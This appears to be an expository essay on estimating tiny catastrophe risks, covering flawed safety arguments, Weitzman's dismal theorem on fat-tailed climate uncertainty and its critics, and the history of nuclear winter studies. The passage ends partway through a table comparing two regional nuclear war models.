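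In Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), the philosopher David Thorstad criticises writers who defend bold claims about the far future by giving them a 1 per cent chance and pointing to the size of the stakes. He argues that countless bold claims compete with one another, and since they cannot all be true, most must have tiny probabilities. He thinks anyone who wants a larger figure should argue for it. Richard Yetter Chappell, one of the writers he criticises, replies that reasonable people disagree about what is initially implausible, so neither side can treat its own view as the default. Chappell adds that refusing to give a number amounts to giving the possibility no weight.

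Thorstad's demand for reasons also applies to colliders, though he was not writing about them, and physicists can partly meet it. They can ask what else would have to be true for a disaster to follow, as Kent did with his five conditions for strangelets. They can also look for evidence that would still hold if the main argument failed. If the estimate still spans a wide range, the most useful step is to work out the break-even value, as Ord and colleagues did with 0.15 per cent, and ask whether the true figure is clearly above or below it.

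From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* objects to the idea that unprecedented disasters must have at least a 1 per cent chance because human reasoning is fallible. Very small probabilities can be reasonable. For example, the chance that 40 tosses of a fair coin all land heads is less than one in a trillion. The objection is right about the 1 per cent minimum, which again mistakes an upper limit for a lower limit. But the coin example also shows why Ord and colleagues were worried. If one coin in a million has two heads, a coin picked at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of landing heads 40 times in a row. Nearly all of that chance comes from the possibility that we were wrong to assume the coin was fair.

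### The dropped pencil

Ord and colleagues argued that we need not forbid every action just because no safety argument is certain. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world, but nobody knows of a plausible way it could. Disaster therefore seems just as likely if we hold on to the pencil, and the two imaginary risks cancel out.

This works for the pencil, but it relies on judging which mechanisms are plausible. Thorstad discusses a similar problem with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward from God is reason enough to believe. Critics reply that some other god might punish believers. Thorstad thinks adding imaginary gods to either side doesn't settle the question, and that we have to compare how likely the rival claims are. With the LHC, published theories predicted that the machine might make black holes, and no comparable theory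 predicted that leaving it switched off would cause a disaster. That difference justified a closer look, though it did not show the risk was large.

Ord and colleagues also applied the argument to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and that people should take reported figures at face value. The estimate in their first example becomes

(0.9 × 10⁻⁹) + (0.1 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 10⁻⁷,

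which is still about 100 times the reported risk. Doubt about the method therefore weakens the correction without removing it. It provides no protection against a bad guess for the chance of catastrophe given failure, which could make the one-in-a-million figure itself far too high.

### Adding a second argument

A second argument can lower the floor, because a catastrophe then becomes likely only if both arguments fail. Suppose each has a one-in-1,000 chance of failure. If they are fully independent, both fail with a probability of one in a million. If the chance of catastrophe in that case is still one in 1,000, the floor drops from one in a million to one in a billion. (The chance of catastrophe might be higher than before, since the failure of two good reasons for safety is more worrying than the failure of one.)

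If both arguments share an assumption that has a one-in-10,000 chance of being false, the probability that both fail is at least one in 10,000, and the floor on the risk is about one in 10 million. The second argument then lowers the risk tenfold instead of a thousandfold, and a third that relied on the same assumption would hardly help.

Engineers had already studied this problem. The safety case for software at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station combined one argument about how carefully the designers had worked with another about tests of the finished system. Bloomfield and Littlewood analysed such combinations with essentially the same formula in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (2004). They cautiously assumed that a claim is false whenever all the arguments for it rest on false assumptions, which means using the ceiling.

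In one example, 4,603 successful tests give 99 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. If there is also a 1 per cent chance that the tests do not represent real use, the total doubt roughly doubles to 2 per cent. Further tests of the same kind cannot bring it below 1 per cent.

In another example, each argument has a 10 per cent chance of resting on a false assumption, and even an argument with sound assumptions leaves 10 per cent doubt. A single argument then gives 81 per cent confidence. How much a second argument adds depends on how often the two fail together.

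| Chance that both assumptions are false | Confidence with two arguments |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent (they always fail together) | 81 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 85.5 per cent |
| 1 per cent (as if independent) | 89.1 per cent |

Bloomfield and Littlewood thought full independence was rarely believable. If engineers discover one of their assumptions is false, they have probably misunderstood the system in other ways too.

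Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, found a plausible case in which adding a second argument cut the remaining doubt to a third. They also found that a second argument can sometimes reduce confidence in a claim even when it fully supports that claim. For instance, a program might pass a check against its specification because the specification is too lax, which would cast doubt on any tests based on the same specification. They took no position on whether this happens with real experts and systems.

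### When independent checks agree on a wrong answer

Physicists have several times made the same mistake in calculations they thought were independent. In 1949 Robert Karplus and Norman Kroll calculated a small correction to the strength of the electron's magnetism. Styer (2012), in *Calculation of the anomalous magnetic moment of the electron*, recounts that they reported "two independent calculations", but one term was about nine times too large and nobody found the error for eight years. Richard Feynman later explained that two groups had compared notes near the end, so their calculations were not independent, though Styer notes that the two groups were actually two colleagues.

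Kinoshita's *Everyone Makes Mistakes* describes similar trouble in Feynman's own work. Feynman and a student, Berman, separately calculated how quickly a particle called the muon decays. Their answers agreed, but both had made the same mistake copying an equation from one page to the next. Feynman and Kinoshita then spent two months working separately on another decay. They agreed with each other but not with Berman, who turned out to be right. Feynman and Kinoshita had started from the same faulty equation, so checking the later steps could not have revealed the error.

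A third case, which came to light in 2001, concerned the muon's magnetism. Bijnens, Pallante and Prades explained in *Comment on the Pion Pole Part of the Light-by-Light Contribution* that their team had calculated one contribution twice and made the same sign mistake both times. The result also matched earlier work, so they saw no reason to doubt it. In *Comment on the sign of the pseudoscalar pole contribution*, Hayakawa and Kinoshita traced their own wrong sign to a convention they had overlooked in their algebra software. A sign can be wrong in only one way, so unrelated mistakes can easily give the same wrong answer. Correcting the sign cut the gap between theory and experiment from 2.6 to 1.6 standard deviations.

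Other physicists exposed that mistake by doing the calculation differently, and Hayakawa and Kinoshita found its cause partly by comparing two software packages. Ord and colleagues recommended this kind of replication, along with independent theories and models that reach the same result. They also proposed a "blue" team to assess the risk and a "red" team to argue that it is real, with each criticising the other's work over several rounds. They thought such methods could often make errors several powers of ten less likely. That seems optimistic unless the teams use different theories and methods, because a red team that shares the blue team's starting assumptions may catch every arithmetic error and still miss an error in those assumptions.

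## Weitzman's dismal theorem and extreme climate change

Ord and colleagues worried about mistakes in safety arguments. In the economics of climate change, a similar difficulty arises even without a mistake, because nobody knows how widely the possible outcomes are spread. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that this ignorance can make the worst outcomes outweigh everything else, a result he named the dismal theorem. It challenged the usual cost-benefit analyses, which compare the cost of cutting emissions with the damage avoided. In most of these analyses, the best policy was to make modest cuts at first and larger ones later.

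### Fat tails

The tails of a probability distribution are its extremes. In a thin tail, such as that of the normal distribution (the bell curve), outcomes become rarer at an ever faster rate as they get more extreme. In a fat tail, they become rarer only slowly. In the Pareto distribution, the standard example of a fat tail, doubling the size of a loss divides the chance of exceeding it by the same factor, however large the loss already is. If the chance of a loss greater than *X* is 1/*X*², that factor is four.

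How far a new record exceeds the old one is a rough clue to whether a quantity has a thin or a fat tail. Conte and Kelly (2021), in *Understanding the Improbable*, compare hurricanes' strength with the damage they do. In 2015 Patricia broke the record for hurricane intensity, measured by low central pressure, by only 1.1 per cent, which suggests a thin tail. Damage varies much more at the top. Katrina did 10 per cent more damage than the next most destructive American hurricane since 1980, which in turn did 44 per cent more than the one after it. A normal distribution fitted to the damage figures implies that one storm in 100 should cost more than $31.1 billion, but three of the 71 storms up to 2017 did.

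A fat tail matters most when the harm grows faster than the probability shrinks. The rarest outcomes then contribute the most to the average harm, and an analyst who leaves them out underestimates it.

### How the theorem works

Economists usually assume that people have constant relative risk aversion, meaning that they are equally reluctant to gamble a given percentage of their consumption whether they are rich or poor. If *C* is consumption, with today's level set at 1, and *η* is the degree of risk aversion, then

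utility = *C*^(1−*η*) ÷ (1 − *η*), and marginal utility = *C*^(−*η*).

Marginal utility is the value of a little extra consumption. With a risk aversion of 2, a common choice, halving people's consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable to them. Cutting it to 1 per cent of today's level makes the extra unit 10,000 times as valuable.

Future consumption is uncertain, so economists work with expected marginal utility, the average over all possible futures. After discounting, it tells them how much people today should give up to guarantee one more unit later. Let *Y* be the logarithm of future consumption. If *Y* follows a normal distribution with a known mean *μ* and a known spread (standard deviation) *s*,

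expected marginal utility = e^(−*ημ* + *η*²*s*²/2),

which is always finite.

Weitzman asked what happens if nobody knows *s* and people have to learn about it from *n* observations, which stand loosely for scientific and economic studies. Before seeing any data, they give each possible spread a weight proportional to *s*^(−*k*), which makes very wide spreads unlikely but not impossible. The data make them less likely still, but no finite number of observations can rule them out.

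A forecast then has to average over every spread that remains possible. The result is a Student-t distribution, which looks almost the same as a normal distribution in the middle but has fat tails, because the few very wide spreads supply most of the extreme outcomes. Far out, the probability density shrinks only in proportion to |*Y*|^(−(*n*+*k*)). Marginal utility meanwhile grows exponentially as consumption collapses, so each part of the bad tail contributes roughly

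e^(*η*|*Y*|) × |*Y*|^(−(*n*+*k*)).

With a risk aversion of 2 and *n* + *k* = 10, the product is about 0.002 at *Y* = −5, where consumption is below 1 per cent of today's. It rises to 0.05 at −10 and about 23,000 at −20, and it keeps growing, so the total is infinite. More data would shift the rapid growth to more negative values of *Y* but would not prevent it, because an exponential eventually overtakes any fixed power.

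The economist John Geweke showed this for the normal distribution in 2001. Weitzman extended the result to a much wider class of starting distributions and applied it to climate change.

### The value of a statistical life

At *Y* = −20, people would consume two billionths of what they do today, which is impossible. Weitzman therefore set a minimum level of consumption, *D*, below which people die, and based it on what people pay to avoid ordinary risks of death. Someone who will pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying values a statistical life at $10 million. *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2011) gives roughly this figure for the United States, equal to about 200 years of average income.

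If *λ* is the value of a statistical life as a multiple of annual consumption, and risk aversion is 2,

*D* = 1 ÷ (1 + *λ*).

A *λ* of 100 puts the minimum at about 1 per cent of today's consumption. But in a global catastrophe, *λ* has to represent the value of civilisation, or of all life on Earth, and people's choices of job or car don't reveal that value. If *λ* is 1,000, the minimum falls to 0.1 per cent. Formally, the dismal theorem states that expected marginal utility rises without limit as *λ* does.

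In Weitzman's example, the world faces a 0.5 per cent chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. If *λ* is 1,000, people should be willing to give up 83 per cent of their consumption to avoid it. If *λ* is 100, the figure is 33 per cent.

### A worked example

A simpler case shows why the minimum matters so much. Suppose future consumption is 1/*x*, where *x* is at least 1 and the chance that it exceeds *X* is 1/*X*². There is then a one-in-100 chance that consumption falls below a tenth of today's level, and a one-in-a-million chance that it falls below a thousandth. Leave out every outcome in which consumption is below some cut-off *e*. The expected marginal utility is

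∫ *x*^*η* × 2*x*^(−3) d*x*, for *x* from 1 to 1/*e*.

With a risk aversion of 2 this comes to 2 ln(1/*e*), and with a risk aversion of 3 it is about 2/*e*.

| Cut-off, as a share of today's consumption | Risk aversion 2 | Risk aversion 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One thousandth | 14 | 2,000 |
| One millionth | 28 | 2 million |

We cannot use data to choose between the rows. Even 1,000 observations would have only about a one-in-1,000 chance of including a single outcome below a thousandth of today's consumption, so we would learn almost nothing from them about how the distribution behaves beyond that point. The figures in the last column also depend on how we treat outcomes below the cut-off. They would rise to about 3,000 and 3 million if we followed Weitzman and counted those outcomes as if consumption had stopped at the minimum.

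With a risk aversion of 1.5, however, the answer approaches 4 without a cut-off. A fat tail in consumption is therefore not enough by itself to make the answer infinite. Weitzman's version is more extreme because the fat tail is in the logarithm of consumption, so the answer is infinite at any constant positive level of risk aversion.

### The tail of climate sensitivity

Weitzman's main evidence concerned climate sensitivity, which is how much the Earth would eventually warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gave a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2 to 4.5°C, but said it could not exclude much higher values. Weitzman used the 22 studies behind this assessment to estimate a 5 per cent chance that climate sensitivity is above 7°C and a 1 per cent chance that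 it is above 10°C.

High values are hard to exclude because of feedbacks. Warming melts ice, for example, and the darker surface underneath absorbs more sunlight. If *f* is the combined strength of the feedbacks,

climate sensitivity = 1.2°C ÷ (1 − *f*).

An *f* of 0.6 gives 3°C of warming, 0.7 gives 4°C, 0.8 gives 6°C and 0.9 gives 12°C. Equal increases in *f* lead to larger and larger increases in temperature, so a thin-tailed uncertainty about feedbacks becomes a fat-tailed uncertainty about warming.

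Weitzman then allowed for greenhouse gases that warming might release from frozen soil and the seabed. He added 0.067 to *f* to account for them, which raised the 5 per cent level to 11.5°C and the 1 per cent level to 22.6°C. He rounded these to 10°C and 20°C and called the results "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

In 2011 Weitzman compared a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed distribution of climate sensitivity, both with a median of 3°C and a 15 per cent chance of exceeding 4.5°C. The table shows what each implies for eventual warming at different concentrations of greenhouse gases, in parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide or its equivalent. The pre-industrial level was 280 ppm.

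| Concentration | Above 5°C, fat tail | Above 5°C, thin tail | Above 10°C, fat tail | Above 10°C, thin tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 ppm | 6.5% | 2.0% | 0.83% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 600 ppm | 15% | 14% | 1.9% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 700 ppm | 25% | 29% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| 800 ppm | 38% | 42% | 4.8% | 0.64% |

The two distributions agree fairly well about 5°C but differ enormously about 10°C at the lower concentrations.

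Temperature matters to the theorem only through the harm it does, and economists knew even less about that harm than about the warming itself. In DICE, a widely used economic model of climate change, 10°C of warming reduces world output by 19 per cent. If the economy grew by 2 per cent a year for two centuries, people would be 44 times as rich as today with that warming, instead of 55 times without it. Weitzman did not believe the loss would be so small. He cited a study of heat stress which found that warming of 11 to 12°C would expose more than half of today's population, at least once a year, to conditions that kill within about six hours. He acknowledged that William Nordhaus of Yale, who created DICE, had never intended its damage formula for such temperatures.

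### Nordhaus on the conditions

Nordhaus accepted that the tails deserve attention but thought the theorem held only under narrow conditions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010), he pointed out that the sum becomes infinite only if the tail is very fat or risk aversion is very high. He also found the standard utility function unrealistic near zero consumption. It implies that the world should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might reduce consumption to zero, even if the chance of impact were 10^(−1,000,000).

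To estimate how fat the tail of consumption is, Nordhaus collected output figures for 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 and looked at the worst ten-year declines. These declines followed a power law with an exponent of about 4.2. Using a more cautious exponent of 3, Nordhaus concluded that the theorem would apply only if risk aversion were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

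This evidence is weaker than it looks. Nordhaus's exponent, like the exponent of 2 in the worked example, describes how the chance of falling below a given level declines, so the threshold for risk aversion should equal the exponent, which makes the threshold 3, not 4. For declines of more than 70 per cent, the estimated exponent was only about 2.4, not far above the risk aversion of 2 that Nordhaus used in DICE. But the most extreme of those observations all came from Liberia, so the estimate is very uncertain. A collapsing country can also trade with its neighbours or receive aid, which would be impossible if the whole world were collapsing.

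Nordhaus also objected that Weitzman combined the 22 climate studies by averaging their upper limits. Averaging the limits from a study with 10 observations and one with 10,000 would give a figure about 18 times too high, because the larger study should count for far more. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman, 2009), Weitzman replied that most climate scientists see the studies as different models of the climate, not as repeated samples from one model. He added that he would still find the chance of exceeding 6.4°C disturbing if it were 2 per cent rather than 5.

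Nordhaus's statistical point is right if the studies are independent, but many of them relied on the same temperature records. The best figure therefore probably lies between the ones the two approaches produce.

Nordhaus used 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data to derive an upper limit of about 12°C for climate sensitivity. A firm limit on temperature would remove the fat tail from the forecast of warming. Weitzman answered that such a limit would not cap the harm, since nobody knows how much damage even 10°C of warming would do.

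### Whether the theorem applies to policy

Other economists objected that an infinite expected marginal utility does not mean people should give up everything they have. In the worked example, suppose people could guarantee future generations a reserve equal to a tenth of today's consumption. Consumption could then never fall below that level, and with a risk aversion of 3, marginal utility could never exceed 1,000. Only the first small contribution to the reserve would be infinitely valuable.

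Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, finds this unconvincing because nobody can send consumption to the future with certainty. Cutting emissions only makes the worst outcomes less likely. If the tail stays fat enough after the cuts, the expected loss remains infinite under every policy. Using the damage formula from DICE and a standard fat-tailed distribution of climate sensitivity, Millner calculates that this happens whenever risk aversion is above 1.5. With a steeper damage formula that Weitzman proposed, the threshold falls to 1.15.

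A better objection comes from ocean physics. The time the Earth takes to reach its final temperature increases roughly with the square of climate sensitivity, so the warming possible by any given date may have a limit even if the eventual warming does not. Millner accepts this but points out that consumption could fall to zero at a finite temperature. Most economic models rule this out by assumption, so people in them would still have something to consume even if the average temperature reached the boiling point of blood. If risk aversion is at least 1, any chance of zero consumption, however small, makes the expected loss infinite.

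That saves the theorem, but the theorem then depends only on a utility function that treats zero consumption as infinitely bad, and no longer on Bayesian learning or the shape of a tail.

### Changing the utility function

Millner therefore thinks the strongest objection concerns the choice of utility function. The simplest remedy is to add a small constant *ν* to consumption, so that marginal utility becomes (*C* + *ν*)^(−*η*) and stays finite at zero consumption. This resembles the cap on utility that Arrow and others preferred as an answer to fanaticism, except that it limits losses instead of gains.

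In the worked example with a risk aversion of 3, an extra unit of future consumption would then be worth, on average, 1 + 1/*ν* times as much as an extra unit today. This is 2 if *ν* is 1, about 1,000 if *ν* is a thousandth, and about a million if *ν* is a millionth. The result now depends on *ν* instead of the cut-off. Millner finds the same pattern in a more general model, where the result changes by a factor of about 100 million as *ν* goes from a thousandth to 1, but changes little as *ν* rises above 1.

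Still, unlike the cut-off, *ν* expresses how bad people think a total collapse would be, which is partly an ethical question that they can discuss without climate data. Millner thinks a value above 1 could be reasonable. But he warns that asking individuals may not settle the matter, because a few extremely risk-averse people can dominate the total for society. The usual models also leave out the effect of a catastrophe on population size.

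Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues (2011), in *Weitzman meets Nordhaus*, tested the remedy in a simplified version of DICE. They added random shocks to output and tried both thin-tailed and fat-tailed distributions. With the standard utility function, fat-tailed shocks gave no finite answer. With a function that limits how bad the worst outcome can be, the best policy was nearly the same for both distributions. At the highest level of uncertainty, the optimal emissions cut in the first decade was 8.59 per cent with thin-tailed shocks and 8.61 per cent with fat-tailed ones.

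Greater uncertainty also made the optimal policy in the model one with slightly smaller emissions cuts and more investment, since a richer society can better absorb a shock. The shocks in the model reduce output by the same proportion however warm the planet is, so cutting emissions doesn't make them smaller or less likely. The model therefore leaves out Weitzman's main reason for cutting emissions, and its result conflicts with his argument less than it appears to. The study does show that economic analysis can still be possible with fat tails.

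If the harm is limited, a fat-tailed distribution may even be preferable to a thin-tailed one. According to Millner, the economist Robert Pindyck found this when he put a ceiling on marginal utility. It could happen with Weitzman's own figures. At 700 ppm, the chance of exceeding 5°C is 29 per cent under the thin-tailed distribution and 25 per cent under the fat-tailed one, so the thin tail is worse if everything above 5°C is about equally bad.

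### What is left of the theorem

The infinite result does not survive these objections. Weitzman later called infinity a "side show" and said his real concern was how much the answer depends on assumptions nobody can check. That concern still holds, because each way of removing the infinity introduces a number, such as *λ*, *e* or *ν*, that can change the result enormously.

The dependence is a matter of degree, and analysts can test for it. Nordhaus gives the example of a building code for an earthquake zone. Planners could start with the worst earthquake expected in 100 years, then repeat the analysis for 1,000 and 10,000 years. They can ignore anything rarer if the safe distance from the fault stops changing, but not if it keeps growing. Weitzman thought anyone who leaves out the tail should have to show that it makes no difference, and this test is a reasonable way to do so.

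Nordhaus also complained that if people accepted the theorem they would "dissolve in a sea of anxiety", because so many imaginable disasters could be infinitely bad. Weitzman replied that besides climate change, only about half a dozen were serious candidates, including asteroids, pandemics, strangelets and runaway computer systems. He thought each might deserve its own analysis. He considered climate change more worrying than asteroids, whose orbits and past impacts scientists know well. By his figures, a climate catastrophe in the next two centuries was thousands of times more likely than a very large asteroid impact.

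This answers the charge of absurdity, but a society cannot spend 83 per cent of its consumption on each of several dangers. It has to decide which to address first, and the theorem provides no way of ranking them.

### Insurance against the tail

Weitzman's practical advice was to treat emissions cuts as insurance. Suppose one adviser tells a homeowner that fire insurance is unnecessary because so few houses burn down, and another recommends full cover. If both seem equally credible, the homeowner should lean towards buying it, because losing an uninsured house is much worse than paying for insurance that turns out to be unnecessary. Similarly, a government that gives equal weight to the fat-tailed and thin-tailed forecasts should act more as if the tail is fat.

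If the tail is fat, keeping greenhouse gases at 500 ppm instead of 700 cuts the chance of more than 10°C of warming from 3.2 per cent to 0.83 per cent. Whether that reduction is worthwhile depends on its cost, which the theorem does not provide. For comparison, Weitzman noted that the United States was already spending about 3 per cent of its national income on a clean environment.

Weitzman thought it unreliable to wait and cut emissions sharply only if the warming turned out to be severe, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long. If the concentration peaked at 800 ppm and all emissions then stopped, it would still be about 650 ppm after a century and 500 ppm after 1,000 years. Waiting has some value, since money spent on clean energy is hard to recover if the danger proves small. But by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to avoid most of the warming.

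Weitzman also wanted more research on the worst outcomes and less on refining estimates of the most likely ones. He supported studying geoengineering, such as putting reflective particles in the upper atmosphere, as an emergency measure, but warned that it might have fat-tailed dangers of its own.

### What later evidence did to the tail

According to Conte and Kelly, studies of modern temperature records had made considerable progress by 2021 in narrowing the upper end of estimates of climate sensitivity. But Conte and Kelly knew of no study that had tested whether the distribution has a fat or thin tail. Most studies report only the middle of the distribution and its 90 or 95 per cent limits, and either kind of tail can fit those figures.

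The IPCC's assessment of that year kept the best estimate at 3°C and narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4°C. It judged a value between 2 and 5°C very likely (at least 90 per cent), though with only medium confidence in the upper limit. That leaves roughly a 5 per cent chance of more than 5°C, whereas Weitzman had given a 5 per cent chance of more than 7°C.

In a rough calculation, a Pareto tail with a median of 3°C and a 5 per cent chance of exceeding 5°C gives a 0.2 per cent chance of exceeding 10°C, compared with 1.4 per cent in Weitzman's 2011 version. A normal distribution through the same two points gives about four in a billion. The new evidence therefore makes warming above 10°C about six times less likely even if the tail is fat, but the choice between a fat and a thin tail still changes the probability by a factor of several hundred thousand.

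Even with better estimates of climate sensitivity, the damage would remain uncertain. Conte and Kelly note that almost no data exist on how economies perform after temperature changes of 7°C or more, so nobody yet knows whether the distribution of consumption has a fat tail.

### Whether policy followed

Weitzman wrote in 2011 that fat tails favour stronger emissions cuts than the standard analysis does, but that it was less clear how much stronger.

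Official cost-benefit analysis continued to cut off the tail, the practice Weitzman had criticised. In 2010 a US government working group estimated the damage done by each tonne of carbon dioxide using a skewed distribution of climate sensitivity with a long upper tail, but it set the probability of a sensitivity above 10°C to zero.

International targets look more like insurance. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments agreed to keep warming well below 2°C, a limit they did not set by balancing costs against benefits. But the 2°C limit predates Weitzman's theorem, since the European Union adopted it in 1996, 13 years before he published the theorem.

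## Nuclear winter from 1983 to the present

In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and cool the climate within weeks, whereas the warming Weitzman worried about builds up over a century or two. According to *Environmental consequences of nuclear war* (Toon, Robock and Turco, 2008), the original theory predicted crop failures that would threaten most of humanity with starvation, including people far from the fighting.

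Only two cities have suffered a nuclear attack. According to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a study ordered by the US Congress, it is unclear whether those attacks affected the global environment. Scientists therefore rely on models and on comparisons with wildfires, volcanic eruptions and the city fires of the Second World War.

### From targets to famine

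The theory depends on a long chain of events. Nuclear weapons hit cities full of wood, plastics and oil, and the flash and blast start many fires. These may merge into a firestorm, a single intense fire that draws in air from all sides and sends up a tall column of smoke. The smoke contains soot, which absorbs sunlight.

Soot that reaches the stratosphere can remain for years because it is above the rain that soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere. The Sun heats the soot, and the warmed air rises and carries it higher. Less sunlight reaches the ground, so temperatures and rainfall drop and harvests shrink. The number of people who starve depends on food stocks, trade and how governments respond.

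The amount of soot that matters for the climate is roughly

bombs × area burned per bomb × fuel per unit of area × share that becomes soot × share that escapes the rain.

Most recent studies start from a war in which India and Pakistan explode 100 bombs of 15 kilotons, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, each burning 13 square kilometres. Suppose each square kilometre holds 300,000 tonnes of fuel (300 kilograms per square metre), 1.6 per cent of the fuel becomes soot and 80 per cent of the soot escapes the rain. The total is

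100 × 13 × 300,000 × 0.016 × 0.8 ≈ 5 million tonnes,

the figure most of these studies use.

Because the factors are multiplied together, their errors multiply too. If each of the five were too high by a factor of two, the answer would be 32 times too high. Independent errors would partly cancel, leaving a typical error of about a factor of five, but the range would still be 1 to 24 million tonnes. The later steps add more uncertainty, and these estimates assume that the model has the right structure, which Ord and colleagues would not take for granted.

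The chain also favours sceptics in one respect, because every link has to hold for a famine to follow. If the soot never rises above the weather, it hardly matters how sensitive crops are to cold.

### The 1983 study and Sagan's threshold

In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks drew attention to the smoke from a nuclear war. They estimated that if wildfires burned for two months, the smoke would cut noon sunlight at the ground by a factor of 2 to 150 over half of the Northern Hemisphere.

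Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan then added smoke from burning cities. Their paper appeared in *Science* in December 1983 and soon became known as TTAPS, after their initials. In its main scenario, a 5,000-megaton war produced about 225 million tonnes of smoke, more than half of it from cities and suburbs. Temperatures in the continental interiors fell by about 35°C, to a low of −23°C.

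The TTAPS model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air over land, with no winds, seasons or oceans. TTAPS estimated that heat from the sea would reduce the cooling in continental interiors by about 30 per cent, which would still have meant a drop of about 25°C.

One of their smaller scenarios had the greatest political effect. A war of only 100 megatons, with 1,000 warheads aimed at city centres, cooled the land almost as much as the main scenario did. Sagan inferred in *Foreign Affairs* that a threshold for climatic catastrophe lay "very roughly" between 500 and 2,000 strategic warheads, and the superpowers had many times that number. But the scenario assumed that every warhead would hit a city centre packed with fuel. The same 1,000 warheads exploded over missile silos would have produced far less soot, so the number of warheads alone could not define a very meaningful threshold.

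Sagan also publicized the theory before *Science* published it. He described it that October in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers across the United States, and presented it at a conference in Washington the next day. About 100 scientists had reviewed the work at a closed meeting in April, but most researchers first heard of it through the press.

Sagan also concluded that if smoke from a successful first strike would ruin the attacker's own harvests, striking first was suicidal even if the other side never fired back. His main opponent was Edward Teller, who had raised the fear of atmospheric ignition in 1942. Ross (2025) recounts in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that Teller called Sagan a "propagandizer". Teller did not deny that the climate might cool, but argued that there were too many uncertainties for anyone to know.

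### Milder results in 1985 and 1986

In a 1985 review, the US National Research Council assumed a slightly larger war, of 6,500 megatons. It estimated 180 million tonnes of smoke, with a range of 20 to 650 million across its scenarios, and cooling of 10 to 20°C.

In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported results from a three-dimensional model with winds, seasons and oceans. Heat from the sea warmed the land, and rain removed much of the smoke. Summer temperatures over northern land fell by roughly 10 to 15°C for a few weeks, which was more like autumn than winter. They thought the probability of the global apocalypse originally predicted was "vanishingly low", and they found no sign of Sagan's threshold.

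Thompson and Schneider's new model weakened the claim that humanity might die out much more than the claim that a great many people might starve. Even a brief drop to autumn temperatures in summer can destroy a harvest, and they expected serious harm to agriculture. Many people nevertheless took their results as a refutation of nuclear winter.

### The Kuwait oil fires

Oil well fires in Kuwait partly tested the theory in 1991. In January, as the Gulf War began, Sagan warned that if Iraq set the wells on fire, the smoke might rise high enough to damage harvests across much of South Asia. Iraqi forces lit more than 600 wells, and the last fires burned until November.

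The smoke made noon as dark as night in places and cooled parts of the Gulf by several degrees, but little of it reached the stratosphere, and it did not damage Asia's harvests. Peter Hobbs and Lawrence Radke, who studied the smoke from aircraft, reported that it was paler and less abundant than expected, stayed low and soon disappeared. Sagan later admitted the mistake in a book.

Sagan's forecast had therefore failed, but the fires were a poor model of a burning city. The wells burned separately over a wide area, so the fires never formed one large column of rising air. Hobbs and Radke measured about 3,400 tonnes of soot a day. At that rate, the fires would have needed four years to release the 5 million tonnes that a war between India and Pakistan might produce within days. The fires showed that a large amount of black smoke does not lift itself into the stratosphere from every starting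 height, but they left open how high a firestorm would carry it.

Wildfires in British Columbia in 2017 gave the opposite result. They sent smoke up to about 12 kilometres, where sunlight heated it, and it rose to 23 kilometres within two months. This confirmed that soot can rise by absorbing sunlight once it gets high enough, though the amount of smoke was far too small to cool the planet noticeably.

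### The war between India and Pakistan

Interest faded after the Cold War and revived in 2007. In *Consequences of regional scale nuclear conflicts* (2007), Toon, Turco and colleagues estimated how much soot 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs would produce in each of 13 countries. They assumed about 11 tonnes of fuel per person, so the estimates varied mainly with how crowded each country's cities were, from 0.85 million tonnes in Israel to 5.2 million in China.

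*Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (Robock, Oman and colleagues, 2007) used a modern climate model to simulate the effects of 5 million tonnes of soot from a regional nuclear war. The bombs used in that war made up less than 0.03 per cent of the explosive power in the world's arsenals. In the model, the world cooled by 1.25°C on average, rainfall fell by about 10 per cent and the effects lasted roughly ten years. The cooling was milder than in the 1980s studies. It lasted longer because older models had not properly represented how sunlight heats soot and makes it rise. For a war between the United States and Russia, the same researchers found cooling at least as great as at the coldest point of the last Ice Age.

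In *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict*, Mills, Toon and colleagues (2014) repeated the regional case with a more detailed model. In the simulation, the soot took 8.7 years to fall to 37 per cent of its starting amount, and average surface temperatures fell to their lowest in 1,000 years. Hot soot also sped up the reactions that destroy ozone, removing 20 to 50 per cent of the ozone above populated areas.

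All three studies estimated the soot by simple multiplication and then placed it high in the atmosphere, without simulating the fires. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues (2018) at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory modelled the fireball, the spreading fire and the rising smoke, and then the climate effects. In their simulation, the fires made 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but only 0.20 to 0.24 million tonnes rose above 12 kilometres. The effects on global temperature were small and could not be distinguished from normal variation after five years.

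Hess (2020), in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, sets out the two approaches side by side.

| | Mills and colleagues | Reisner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Dense Asian cities, well above what a firestorm needs | A suburb of Atlanta, about 10 kg per square metre |
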